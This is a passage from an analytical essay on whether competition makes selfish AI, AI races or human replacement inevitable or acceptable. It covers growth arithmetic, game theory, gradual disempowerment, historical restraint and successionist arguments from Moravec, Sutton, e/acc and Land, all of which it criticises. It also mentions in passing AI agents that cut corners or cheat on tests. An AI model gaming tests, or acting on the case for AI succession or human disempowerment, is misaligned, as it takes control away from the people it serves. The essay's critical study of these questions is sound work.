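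Locusts are the clearest case in theory, but something has to produce them. An owner who sends out probes usually wants something back, such as energy, knowledge or a place to live, and so has little reason to build a locust, which returns nothing. Locusts could also arise by drift, if agents that learned to seek growth as a means came to value it for its own sake and so grew faster, though near-exact digital copying would make this rarer than in animals. Carlsmith admits that he has picked the rival for which the strategy-stealing assumption fails, and that real competition may never produce such a rival.

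He also doubts that a world of locusts would be entirely worthless. The locusts would have to build spaceships and outthink each other, so they would be highly intelligent, and perhaps anything that can model itself and the world is conscious to some degree. He has less hope for pleasure and kindness. Agents might cooperate with the strong because it benefits them, but that gives them no reason to be kind to the weak.

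### A tenth of a percentage point

How much ground good values would lose depends on the size of their handicap and how long the competition lasts. Suppose two groups each own half of the world's wealth. One spends a little on what it enjoys and grows by 3% a year, while the other reinvests everything. The table shows the first group's share of the total.

| Years | Rival grows 3.1% a year | Rival grows 4% a year |
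|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.6% | 27.6% |
| 500 | 38.1% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 27.5% | 0.006% |
| 5,000 | 0.8% | Practically nothing |

A growth handicap of a tenth of a percentage point barely changes a group's relative wealth over a century, but nearly wipes it out over five thousand years. The table gives only relative wealth, though, and after 1,000 years the slower group is almost seven trillion times as rich as when it started. If its property is secure, it can hold far more concerts than it could at the start, however much its neighbours own. It loses out only on things in fixed supply that it still has to buy, such as land, because richer rivals can outbid it.

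If property isn't secure, relative wealth matters a great deal. Suppose the rival will attack as soon as it is three times as rich, because that guarantees victory. With the smaller handicap, this happens after about 1,130 years, and the slower group loses everything. If defence is easier and an attacker must be ten times as rich, the attack comes after about 2,370 years. As long as both groups keep growing, better defences only delay the slower group's loss.

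A limit to growth can change this outcome. Ten thousand years of 3% growth would multiply the economy by about 10¹²⁸, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so growth at this rate has to stop well before then. If it stops after 1,000 years, the rival is 2.6 times as rich and never reaches the threefold advantage it needs. With the larger handicap, the rival reaches that advantage in about 114 years, long before any such limit applies.

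The slower group can also use Christiano's method and reinvest everything until growth ends. It then keeps its half, but only if generations of people leave the money alone. Few human institutions have shown that much patience, though an AI trustee might manage it.

The same reasoning applies to space. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, settlers can reach only a finite number of galaxies, so the race has an end. A probe can carry instructions to build something worthwhile once the race is over, and they weigh almost nothing compared with the rest of its cargo. If they slow the probe by one part in a hundred billion, it falls a tenth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years, which is much less than the typical distance between neighbouring stars. But a fleet with a handicap of 0.1% would lose a ten-light-year lead after 10,000 light-years, about a tenth of the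 way across the Milky Way. So patient settlers can keep up in a finite universe only if their values handicap them very little along the way.

Whether settlers could then keep what they had claimed depends on whether space favours the defender. Distance helps the defender, who can build weapons on the spot while an attacker has to haul them between stars. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence wins out at about 80%, and so expected unchecked locusts to reduce the future's value by roughly a fifth. But the most efficient structures for using a star's energy may be large, slow targets. Nobody has ever fought an interstellar war, and Carlsmith is struck by how confidently people tell him that defence would have the advantage.

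### The price of stopping the race

If some values have a lasting disadvantage, Carlsmith sees no way to protect them except to limit the competition. Someone would have to stop others from creating locusts, or restrict how fast anyone may expand, reproduce or arm. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. A power that can prevent every dangerous rival can also prevent harmless ones, and it may turn out tyrannical, incompetent or stagnant.

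He tentatively concludes that the best futures would still need a good deal of this control, at least against locust-like values. That seems right if such values are likely to appear and defence is weak. If either condition fails, the control could easily do more damage than the competition. Nobody can know yet whether both conditions hold, which is a reason to be wary of any arrangement that later generations couldn't undo.

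### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a version of this that could start within ordinary politics and business. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they couldn't function without people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideologies need people to pass them on. Votes and consumer choices give people some explicit control, but this dependence also gives them leverage, even where their formal rights are weak.

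AI could remove the dependence without any AI disobeying anyone. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper software beats one that doesn't, and wages fall. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from drones has less reason to listen to citizens who neither pay taxes nor fight. Individual income and payroll taxes now provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. Culture also changes as AI systems write more of what people read and become their companions, and the ideas that spread best are increasingly those that suit machines.

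The three changes also reinforce each other. Companies that earn their money from AI can pay for lobbying and persuasive media, and the resulting laws and attitudes make it easier to replace more people. Politics then becomes a less reliable way to correct the economy, because the economy has already influenced it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with humans permanently unable to influence their own future, without anyone having decided on that outcome.

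Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this could happen if AI systems reliably and cheaply do what their users intend. People could then ask their own AIs whether they were losing power and what to do about it, and have them negotiate, vote shares and draft laws on their behalf. This is strategy-stealing again, and it's a serious objection, but it works best for people who own something. A shareholder with a loyal AI adviser can protect her position, while a truck driver with no savings has nothing to bargain with, however good the advice he gets. Good advice also doesn't get the fish farmers out of their trap unless it helps them make an agreement that holds.

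A related objection is that people who lose their jobs can still keep their property. Pensioners don't work, yet in most rich democracies they are among the most powerful groups of voters. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw them too, and AI systems won't. Property rights also last only as long as a state enforces them. If a small group of people controlled the state and its machines, everyone else would be powerless, but this would be an oligarchy, which has different remedies from a complete loss of human control.

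History also only partly supports the argument. Slave owners and feudal lords depended completely on other people's labour and treated those people terribly, so being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. A government that doesn't need its taxpayers also doesn't always turn on them. Several oil states have used their revenue to pay for repression, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, its effects will depend heavily on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

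## From "favoured" to "inevitable"

If a country's institutions affect what AI does to its people, the outcome isn't fixed in advance. Some writers think it is. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, make an especially bold claim of this kind in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from the bottom. In the long run, they write, AIs that fully replace workers "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable". They go from a forecast about what will "likely" be more competitive to a conclusion that leaves nobody any say in whether these AIs are created.

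### What the step needs

To get from "competition favours X" to "X will happen whatever anyone does", a forecaster needs four further claims:

1. The pressure towards X is stronger than the forces against it.
2. The pressure lasts.
3. Variants with X keep arising.
4. Nobody can change what gets rewarded.

Any of these can fail in a market that favours X. In the worked example, auditors could outweigh the corner-cutters' advantage by catching a tenth of them each round. If the corner-cutters had started with 1% of the market, and customers had learned to check their work after ten rounds, their share would have stopped growing at about 2.6%. And if developers withdraw every corner-cutting agent and train no new ones, there are none left for competition to favour.

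The argument depends mostly on the fourth claim, which people often defend with evidence for a weaker one. The political forecast that governments won't regulate AI may well be right, but it doesn't show that they can't.

X also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. Most of Barnett and colleagues' evidence is about whether someone will invent a technology at all. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact before 1519, yet both had irrigation, currency and bureaucrats.

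This is decent evidence that useful inventions rarely depend on one inventor. But a list of things people invented twice leaves out anything nobody invented, and some easy inventions took a very long time. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. The evidence is also little guide to the form a technology takes. Britain and the United States both have cars, but Americans are several times as likely to die on the roads. So the case that someone will build very capable AI is much stronger than the case that it will be selfish.

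### From "may" to "will"

People who fear AI move from "favoured" to "inevitable" just as people who welcome it do. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a race between countries and companies "who feel they must rapidly build and deploy AIs". A few lines later, they "are forced to rapidly develop and adopt AI systems". Feeling that you must act is different from having no choice. The three go on to propose policies against the race, so they can't really mean that it will continue whatever anyone does.

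The 2026 post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes a starker example from Hunter Ash, a writer with little sympathy for AI safety. Ash first says that mutual deterrence can't stop people from building AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most human mental work) unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. A few sentences later he drops that condition and writes, "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post also quotes, is more careful. He thinks an arms control deal would be very unstable and the odds of a good one slim, which is a forecast that could prove wrong.

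Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that humanity faces a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", as Quartz reported. He calls the test inevitable, but considers disaster only plausible, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes a hedge from the same essay: "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". The hedge fits awkwardly with "inevitable", but including it is better than leaving it out.

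Others state their conditions and keep to them, as Dafoe did for military competition. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) examine what follows if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and if states are rational and well informed. They conclude that the same assumptions that seem to make a race necessary also make it disastrous. Rivals would have reason to attack a project that threatened to dominate them, and an AI that improved fast enough to give such an advantage would be especially hard to control.

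### "If we do not, someone else will"

Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. They are claiming that if we held back, others would take our place. Whether this is true depends on how soon the others would act, how much of our work they would replace, and how our behaviour would affect theirs.

When one person leaves a project, others can replace them almost perfectly. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and the first test still went ahead the following July. But if the whole American project had stopped, replacing it would have taken longer. The Soviet Union didn't test its first bomb until 1949, and that bomb was largely a copy of an American design that spies had passed on.

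AI has the same complication, because a follower that trains its models on the leader's outputs needs a leader. According to an article in Lawfare, knowledge about AI leaks and competitors quickly copy it, so followers are never far behind, which seems to support the replacement argument. But if the leader stopped, the followers might take much longer to reach the next stage than their present lag suggests.

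A careful developer can make a stronger version of the argument by claiming that whoever replaced it would be more reckless. Suppose five companies are equally likely to build the first dangerous system, and the chance of disaster is 10% if the careful company builds it and 20% if any of the others does. The overall risk is 18%, and it rises to 20% if the careful company leaves, so staying seems right.

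But suppose its presence makes the other four hurry, raising their risk from 20% to 23%. The overall risk with the careful company in the race is then 20.4%, so everyone would be safer if it left. The break-even point is a rise of only 2.5 percentage points, which would be hard for anyone inside the company to notice.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* makes this point about countries, arguing that an American effort to build a dominant AI might look like a good bet by itself but become a bad one once rivals react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise argue that deterrence and cooperation can influence whether opponents race. The claim that someone else will build it may therefore be true partly because we are building it.

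### Two games

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that holds back while the other races gets 0. The kind of game depends on what the developer that races alone gets.

| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 5 | 5 | 2 |

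If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average. If racing alone is worth 3, racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, on average, so holding back is better only when p is above two-thirds. If racing alone is worth 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p on average, which is more than 4p, so racing is better however likely the rival is to hold back.

Game theorists call the game with the 3 a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. They call the game with the 5 a prisoner's dilemma, where a deal needs penalties because each side gains by cheating. In a stag hunt, each side needs only enough confidence that the other is keeping the deal.

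In a model from the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out what separates the two games. Two countries choose normal or accelerated development of AGI. The country that builds it first gets A and the other gets B. A country that develops at normal speed against an accelerating rival wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

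(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by what winning adds. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 20%, the left-hand side is 1.8. With a danger cost of 1, accelerating is always the better choice. With a cost of 3, the game resembles a stag hunt despite the paper's title, and a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same.

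The model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so it can't be evidence that AGI is inevitable. It also assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger, so a country whose rival has accelerated loses nothing by joining in. This assumption probably makes racing look better than it is.

In a version with repeated rounds, whether restraint is stable depends partly on how close AGI is. In the case with a danger cost of 1, the temptation to accelerate exceeds that cost by 0.8. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it earns each country about 0.04 more per round in the meantime than racing alone would. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn 0.8 more. If racing also brings in more money before AGI arrives, as it may for a company with impatient investors, this support for restraint disappears.

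*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches a similar result by considering the chance of catastrophe. If a world where nobody builds superintelligence is worth 0, winning is worth +W and catastrophe is worth −D, building alone is tempting only if the chance of catastrophe is below W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If the two are equally large, it's 50%, which is roughly where Ash put it.

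The harm from losing to a rival doesn't appear in this formula, so the post concludes that fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That's correct, but the fear still raises how confident each side must be that the other will hold back. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20% chance. If losing is as bad as winning is good, each side should hold back when it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is five times as bad, the figure rises to 71%, so two sides that would both rather stop can easily end up racing.

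The size of the prize is also open to dispute. One reader of the post objected that fast progress could let an individual leader live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. Someone who believes this will accept a lot of risk.

### Which game are AI developers in?

Public appeals don't settle which game the developers are in. In July 2026 several OpenAI researchers signed a petition on pacing AI development, and one of them, Leo Gao, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. But in both games each side prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, by 4 to 2, so the appeal is consistent with either. It is evidence only against a third possibility, that the developers would rather race even if everyone could stop together, and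 it is weak evidence because researchers don't decide what their employers do.

A developer that is confident its rivals are holding back will slow down too in a stag hunt, but will take advantage of them in a prisoner's dilemma. To tell which game developers are in, researchers could look at cases where one company publicly postponed a model for safety reasons, and check whether the others then spent more or less time on testing. Internal documents would be better evidence, since a plan to exploit a rival's pause would strongly suggest a prisoner's dilemma.

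Two executives in the same race may face different games. If the threshold is a 10% chance of catastrophe, an executive who puts the chance at 20% is in a stag hunt, while one who puts it at 2% faces the temptation of a prisoner's dilemma. If the cautious executive knows this, she can't count on her rival to hold back unless there is some way to enforce the deal.

### Talking a race into existence

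In a stag hunt, a change of belief can start a race by itself. Suppose each developer thinks the other is 80% likely to hold back. Holding back is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both hold back. If a lobbyist persuades both that the chance is only 60%, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. Both then race, which appears to confirm what the lobbyist told them.

Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. The United States built it largely because it feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany had given up on a full-scale bomb programme in 1942. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small Soviet project into a crash programme, so the American effort to beat Germany helped to start a real race with the Soviet Union.

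Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) warned that talk of an AI race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. Such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) applies this warning to China. It concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

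Those who spread the story often have something to gain. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, big technology companies promote it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and the investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation. Their stake in the claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false.

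The evidence that Rendall and colleagues collect suggests that neither China nor the United States is racing very hard. China doesn't talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has let Nvidia sell China some of its powerful H200 chips, which would be odd if it thought it was in a race for survival. However, public behaviour is a poor guide to what a secretive government intends, and a country short of advanced chips might look unhurried even if it was trying hard. Rendall and colleagues also think China may feel forced to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

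There is less evidence that race talk changes what people do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people act as governments and AI companies. Its facilitators often saw good safety work undone because a state that was behind started a conflict to stop its rival from securing lasting dominance. This fits the theory, but people playing a game about an AI race already have the idea of a race in mind, and they face no real consequences for starting a war.

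### Technologies that people chose not to build

The research group AI Impacts has a project on "resisted technological temptations". These are cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because it would harm others. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the group, and others have suggested candidates such as geoengineering and the genetic engineering of humans.

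*Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) covers a wider range of cases. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. Between 31 and 38 countries ran or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and most gave them up. Maas thinks we underestimate restraint because weapons that were never built get less attention than those that were.

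Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study. Plenty would fail the AI Impacts test. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them, so that case doesn't show restraint. Maas says electric cars lost out in the 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but weak batteries must have contributed. In other cases the reason was cost or office politics. These cases still count against the idea that competition forces every useful technology into existence, but they don't show that people can give one up because it's dangerous.

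Barnett and colleagues reply that restraint is easy when a technology has good substitutes, as nuclear power does. They say the real test is a technology that does something nothing else can. Their examples are nuclear weapons and the failed attempts to control the printing press, the export of British industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and strong encryption in the 1990s.

The last two of these are weak examples. Britain wanted to keep its machines to itself, and the American government used strong encryption while restricting everyone else's. Their failure shows that it's hard to keep a monopoly on a useful technology, but not what happens when all the leading countries want to stop.

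Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real exception, but say that it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. That's reasonable, but someone defending the theory could say of any technology people resist that it wasn't advantageous enough. To test the theory fairly, someone would have to rate the advantages of many proposed technologies using only what people knew at the time, and then check which ones got built.

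Both sides cite nuclear weapons as evidence because one asks whether everyone who could build the bomb did, and the other asks whether anyone did. Only nine states have it, so the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes.

Maas doesn't claim that the record makes restraint likely for AI. Past projects were easier to stop when they needed years of work before earning anything, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. AI earns money at every stage and many companies build it, but the public has become less friendly to it. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

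### One defector may be enough

The best defence of the inevitability step starts from the fact that one group can create a technology by succeeding once, so preventing it requires everyone to hold back for ever. If the chance that somebody breaks the restraint is 1% a year, it will probably fail within 70 years, and its chance of surviving 500 years is below 1%. If 20 groups each have a 1% chance a year of breaking it, it will probably fail within four years.

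Honest disagreement makes this worse. Suppose ten developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to build, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. Rendall and colleagues mention this problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so the number of groups that could defect will probably grow.

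The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in the world.

This defence strongly supports the claim that someone will eventually build very capable AI, but it is weaker for other claims of inevitability. The Soviet programme broke the treaty, but most countries still have no biological weapons. One defector can settle everyone's future only if nobody can contain what it builds, which might be true of a superintelligence but not of an AI agent that cheats on its tests. And if the aim is to avoid *unsafe* AI, restraint only has to last until somebody knows how to build a safe version or defend against the unsafe ones. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, and a delay might be enough here.

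The arithmetic also assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total chance of failure stays below 20% for ever. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms raise the risk, but better monitoring would lower it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, a proponent of gradual disempowerment, makes a related criticism of Mechanize in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He says humanity isn't a very coordinated agent now, but it could become better at acting as one and deliberately choose its path through the possible technologies. This is speculative, as is the assumption that coordination will stay as bad as it is.

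Even if the risk were the same every year, people's choices would still matter, because they could lower it. Rendall and colleagues consider it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run, yet people still try to prevent nuclear war. Lowering a constant annual risk from 1% to 0.1% would extend the time to an even chance of failure from 69 years to 693.

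## From "favoured" to "acceptable"

If AI were certain to replace people as the dominant force on Earth, that would be a reason to prepare, but it wouldn't make the outcome good. Everyone dies eventually, and hardly anyone concludes that murder is harmless. Yet some writers treat the expected success of intelligent machines as a reason to welcome it, and others treat it as a reason to blame nobody. This step from expecting an outcome to accepting it is much older than AI, and so are the replies to it.

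### The missing premise

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality reason for a while about what God or people are like, then suddenly switch from "is" to "ought" without ever explaining the change. Most philosophers read this as the logical point that premises that only describe the world can't by themselves establish what anyone should do.

"Agents that cut corners spread faster" doesn't imply "it's fine to cut corners". The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that whatever spreads faster is fine, but then somebody has to defend that premise, which would also make the spread of measles fine. Facts still matter once we have a moral premise. For example, if firms shouldn't endanger strangers, it's very important to know which AI agents endanger them.

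In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore attacked a popular way round the gap, which is to define "good" as something natural, such as "pleasant" or "more evolved", so that the definition seems to supply the "ought". Moore called this the naturalistic fallacy. His test was to ask whether something more evolved is also good. This is a sensible question, but if the two terms meant the same thing, it would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

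Many philosophers think Moore claimed too much. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, even though "good" and the name of that property differ in meaning. But chemists needed experiments to show what water was, and someone who thinks goodness is fitness also needs evidence.

### Spencer and Huxley

One of Moore's targets was Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864. In *Social Statics* (1851), Spencer wrote that when people are too weak to survive, "it is best they should die". He opposed state help for the poor, though he approved of private charity. He later judged conduct to be better the more evolved it was.

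Spencer also believed that evolution was leading towards happiness and peaceful cooperation. If he was right, people would have a good reason to go along with evolution, but the reason would be the happiness. Moore noticed that Spencer never quite decided whether he was relying on the happiness or on evolution itself. Enthusiasts for AI often leave the same thing unclear.

T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, replied to this way of thinking in an 1893 lecture at Oxford. He called the struggle for existence the "cosmic process" and said that a society makes moral progress by combating it, since the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist. In an introduction he added the next year, he compared society to a garden, which survives only as long as a gardener keeps out the plants that would otherwise take over.

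Spencer objected that morality had evolved too, so it could hardly be opposed to evolution. Huxley admitted that this was strictly true. This does little to weaken his argument, because the gardener and the weeds both evolved and people still have to choose between them. But Huxley's slogan goes too far if taken literally. Selection produced parents' love for their children, and nobody should combat that. A trait's success under selection is no reason either to approve of it or to fight it.

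### Mind children

The argument's best-known image for AI comes from *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec foresees humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he writes that by the 2050s robots could replace people in every essential task, including research and running companies. People would keep the Earth as a nature reserve, subsidised from space, while machines expanded into the rest of the universe.

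He adds that this development "can be viewed as a very natural one". Humans pass on both DNA and culture, and culture evolves much faster. Machines would carry on the culture without the DNA, so in a sense our descendants would be taking over.

The hidden premise is that the valuable part of humanity is in the culture and that the machines will keep it. Moravec comes close to stating this in his later book *Robot*, quoted by the bookseller AbeBooks, where he writes that the machines will "share our goals and values". If they did, much of the objection to them would disappear, but this is a forecast, and competition gives no particular reason to believe it. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) hoped that culture would escape its "limiting Darwinian roots", yet he also expected slow-learning robots to lose the battle for economic survival to a rival manufacturer's product, which means that his machine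 heirs would still be under selection.

Moravec didn't think a natural outcome was good enough for himself either. He found it "disappointing" that people might end up staring stupidly at machines that explained their discoveries in baby talk. He wanted to join the machines by moving human minds into better hardware.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes a more explicit case. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four steps:

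1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. All four steps and the conclusion are forecasts. He then encourages people to feel positive about the succession and says "we should be proud".

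Sutton does give reasons for the pride. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building a mind would be a triumph of that effort. He also describes four great stages of the universe: dust, stars, life and designed things. This view has a hidden premise, that a later stage is better than an earlier one, or at least worth what those in the earlier one would lose. The premise is doubtful, because the stage after designed things may be the one in which all the stars have burned out, and few people look forward to that.

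Patel accepted all four steps and still objected. He pointed out that Nazis were humans, and that nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of Nazis because they were family. He also argued that a Russian who wanted change in the 1900s should have asked which change before supporting it. Sutton answered that humanity's record isn't very good and that most people have little influence on world events anyway. He warned against feeling entitled to the future because we were here first.

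But he also said that any change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. Anyone who takes that condition seriously has to oppose a succession that most people reject, however competitive the successors are. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton had argued in 2023 that it may one day be desirable, even necessary, to grant autonomy to advanced AI. Granting autonomy is also something people could decline to do.

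### Heat and intelligence

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The movement's founding notes urge people to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean a thermodynamic tendency towards civilisations that capture ever more usable energy. They add that the movement has no particular loyalty to biological life.

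There is real physics in the background. For a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings, a result from the 1990s compares how likely a process is with how likely it is to run backwards:

P(forward)/P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process produces, roughly how much it spreads energy out, and k is a constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore extremely unlikely to reverse, which is why nobody sees an egg unscramble. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England used this kind of reasoning to work out the minimum heat something must give off when it copies itself.

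But the equation compares a process with its own reverse, not with its competitors, so it doesn't show that whatever uses the most energy wins. A forest fire releases energy far faster than a forest does, yet forests persist. The equation also doesn't show that the outcome deserves support. Support matters only if physics doesn't guarantee the outcome, and in that case people need a reason to give it. The founding notes supply one by describing the energy as turned into "utility", a word that already means something worth having.

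Accelerationists make a better argument when they leave out entropy and say that economic growth has made people healthier, richer and longer-lived. This is true, and it's a serious reason not to slow a useful technology. But the argument is based on benefits to people, so it can't justify a future without people.

Nick Land, the British philosopher whose 1990s writing inspired earlier accelerationists, is less interested in benefits to people. In a 2013 blog post, *Against Orthogonality*, he attacked the idea that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. He argued that every purpose in nature began as a means of survival, and that an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that serves any other goal. He concluded that competition will select for intelligence whose goal is more intelligence, and asked, "Do you really want to fight this?"

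"Yes" is a perfectly good answer. Land assumes, without saying so, that intelligence is worth having for its own sake, whatever it does to everything else. When people complain that they wouldn't survive, he replies that sadness isn't an argument. That is fair, but the fact that something would win isn't an argument for it either. His forecast is shaky too. By Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, a mind that loves music can put the music off and work just as hard at improving itself as a mind that values only intelligence.

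### Descendants with strange values

In essays from 2023, Hanson argued that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. Our distant descendants would have values that shocked us even if nobody built AI. A medieval monk would be horrified by modern Europe, and we don't think he should have had a veto over it. Since AIs will grow out of human culture, Hanson counts them as descendants too. He suspects that people who accept change from their great-grandchildren but not from machines are prejudiced against minds that seem different.

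This is a good challenge to anyone who wants to freeze today's values, but it rests on the unstated premise that we accept any change in our human descendants, which we don't. Patel's point about the Nazis applies here too. We can also nearly take for granted that human descendants will be able to feel pain and will usually have some affection for their children. An AI trained on human writing may pick up much of this, as Hanson expects, but someone would have to check whether it had.

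The speed of the change also matters. If values drift over ten generations, each generation can argue with its children, and the people who would have hated the result die before it arrives. If AIs took over within thirty years, people alive today would be the losers.

Joe Carlsmith concedes more to Hanson than most people who worry about AI do. In a 2024 lecture on his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith pointed out that the standard case for fearing AI rests on the claim that even slightly different values lead to very different worlds once somebody powerful enough pursues them to the limit, whether or not that somebody is a machine. If so, you should also fear a superintelligent version of your best friend or your mother, and if that fear isn't sensible, the argument proves too much.

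### Arguments that don't need a winner

A good way to find a hidden appeal to fitness is to imagine that the AIs are dying out. Land would then have no case for them and Moravec's case would be much weaker, but three other arguments would be as strong as before.

#### AIs might have good lives

If an AI can enjoy things, its enjoyment may matter as much as anyone's. Software doesn't age or fall ill, and a single data centre might hold more happy minds than a city. Someone who wants as much good in the world as possible could then prefer a future of mostly digital minds. If those minds were losing to humans, this person would want to help them.

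Nobody knows which systems, if any, have experiences, and competition may not favour the ones that do. If some AIs do have wonderful lives, that is a reason to create them and treat them well, but not a reason to lose people. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so digital minds could leave the entire planet to humans and still have nearly all the energy in the solar system. A strict maximiser would want the Earth's share too, but successors who refused to spare so little would give us reason to doubt that they were kind.

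#### Favouring humans might be prejudice

People once thought skin colour determined whose suffering counted, and many still think species does. If a mind thinks and feels as you do, it's hard to see why being made of silicon should matter. Elon Musk says the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side against digital life.

Carlsmith's *Gentleness and the artificial Other* asks people to approach AIs with curiosity and care. But it also recalls Timothy Treadwell, who loved the grizzly bears of Alaska and spent thirteen summers among them, until one killed and ate him. Treadwell wasn't wrong to find bears wonderful, and the bear wasn't evil, but being gentle with a creature doesn't guarantee that it will be gentle back.

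So the charge of prejudice applies to people who object to AIs because of what they're made of, but not to people who object to what an AI would do and would object equally to a human who did it. If people have a right not to be killed, they have it against cleverer and happier beings too. Otherwise a clever, happy person would be allowed to murder a less clever, unhappy one. Impartiality also requires counting the interests of eight billion humans, which successionists don't always do.

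#### Our own values are products of selection

People love their children and resent cheats largely because ancestors who did so left more descendants. If this history doesn't discredit our values, it seems unfair to dismiss an AI's values because competition shaped them. And if apes had stopped evolution to protect their own values, there would have been no music or medicine.

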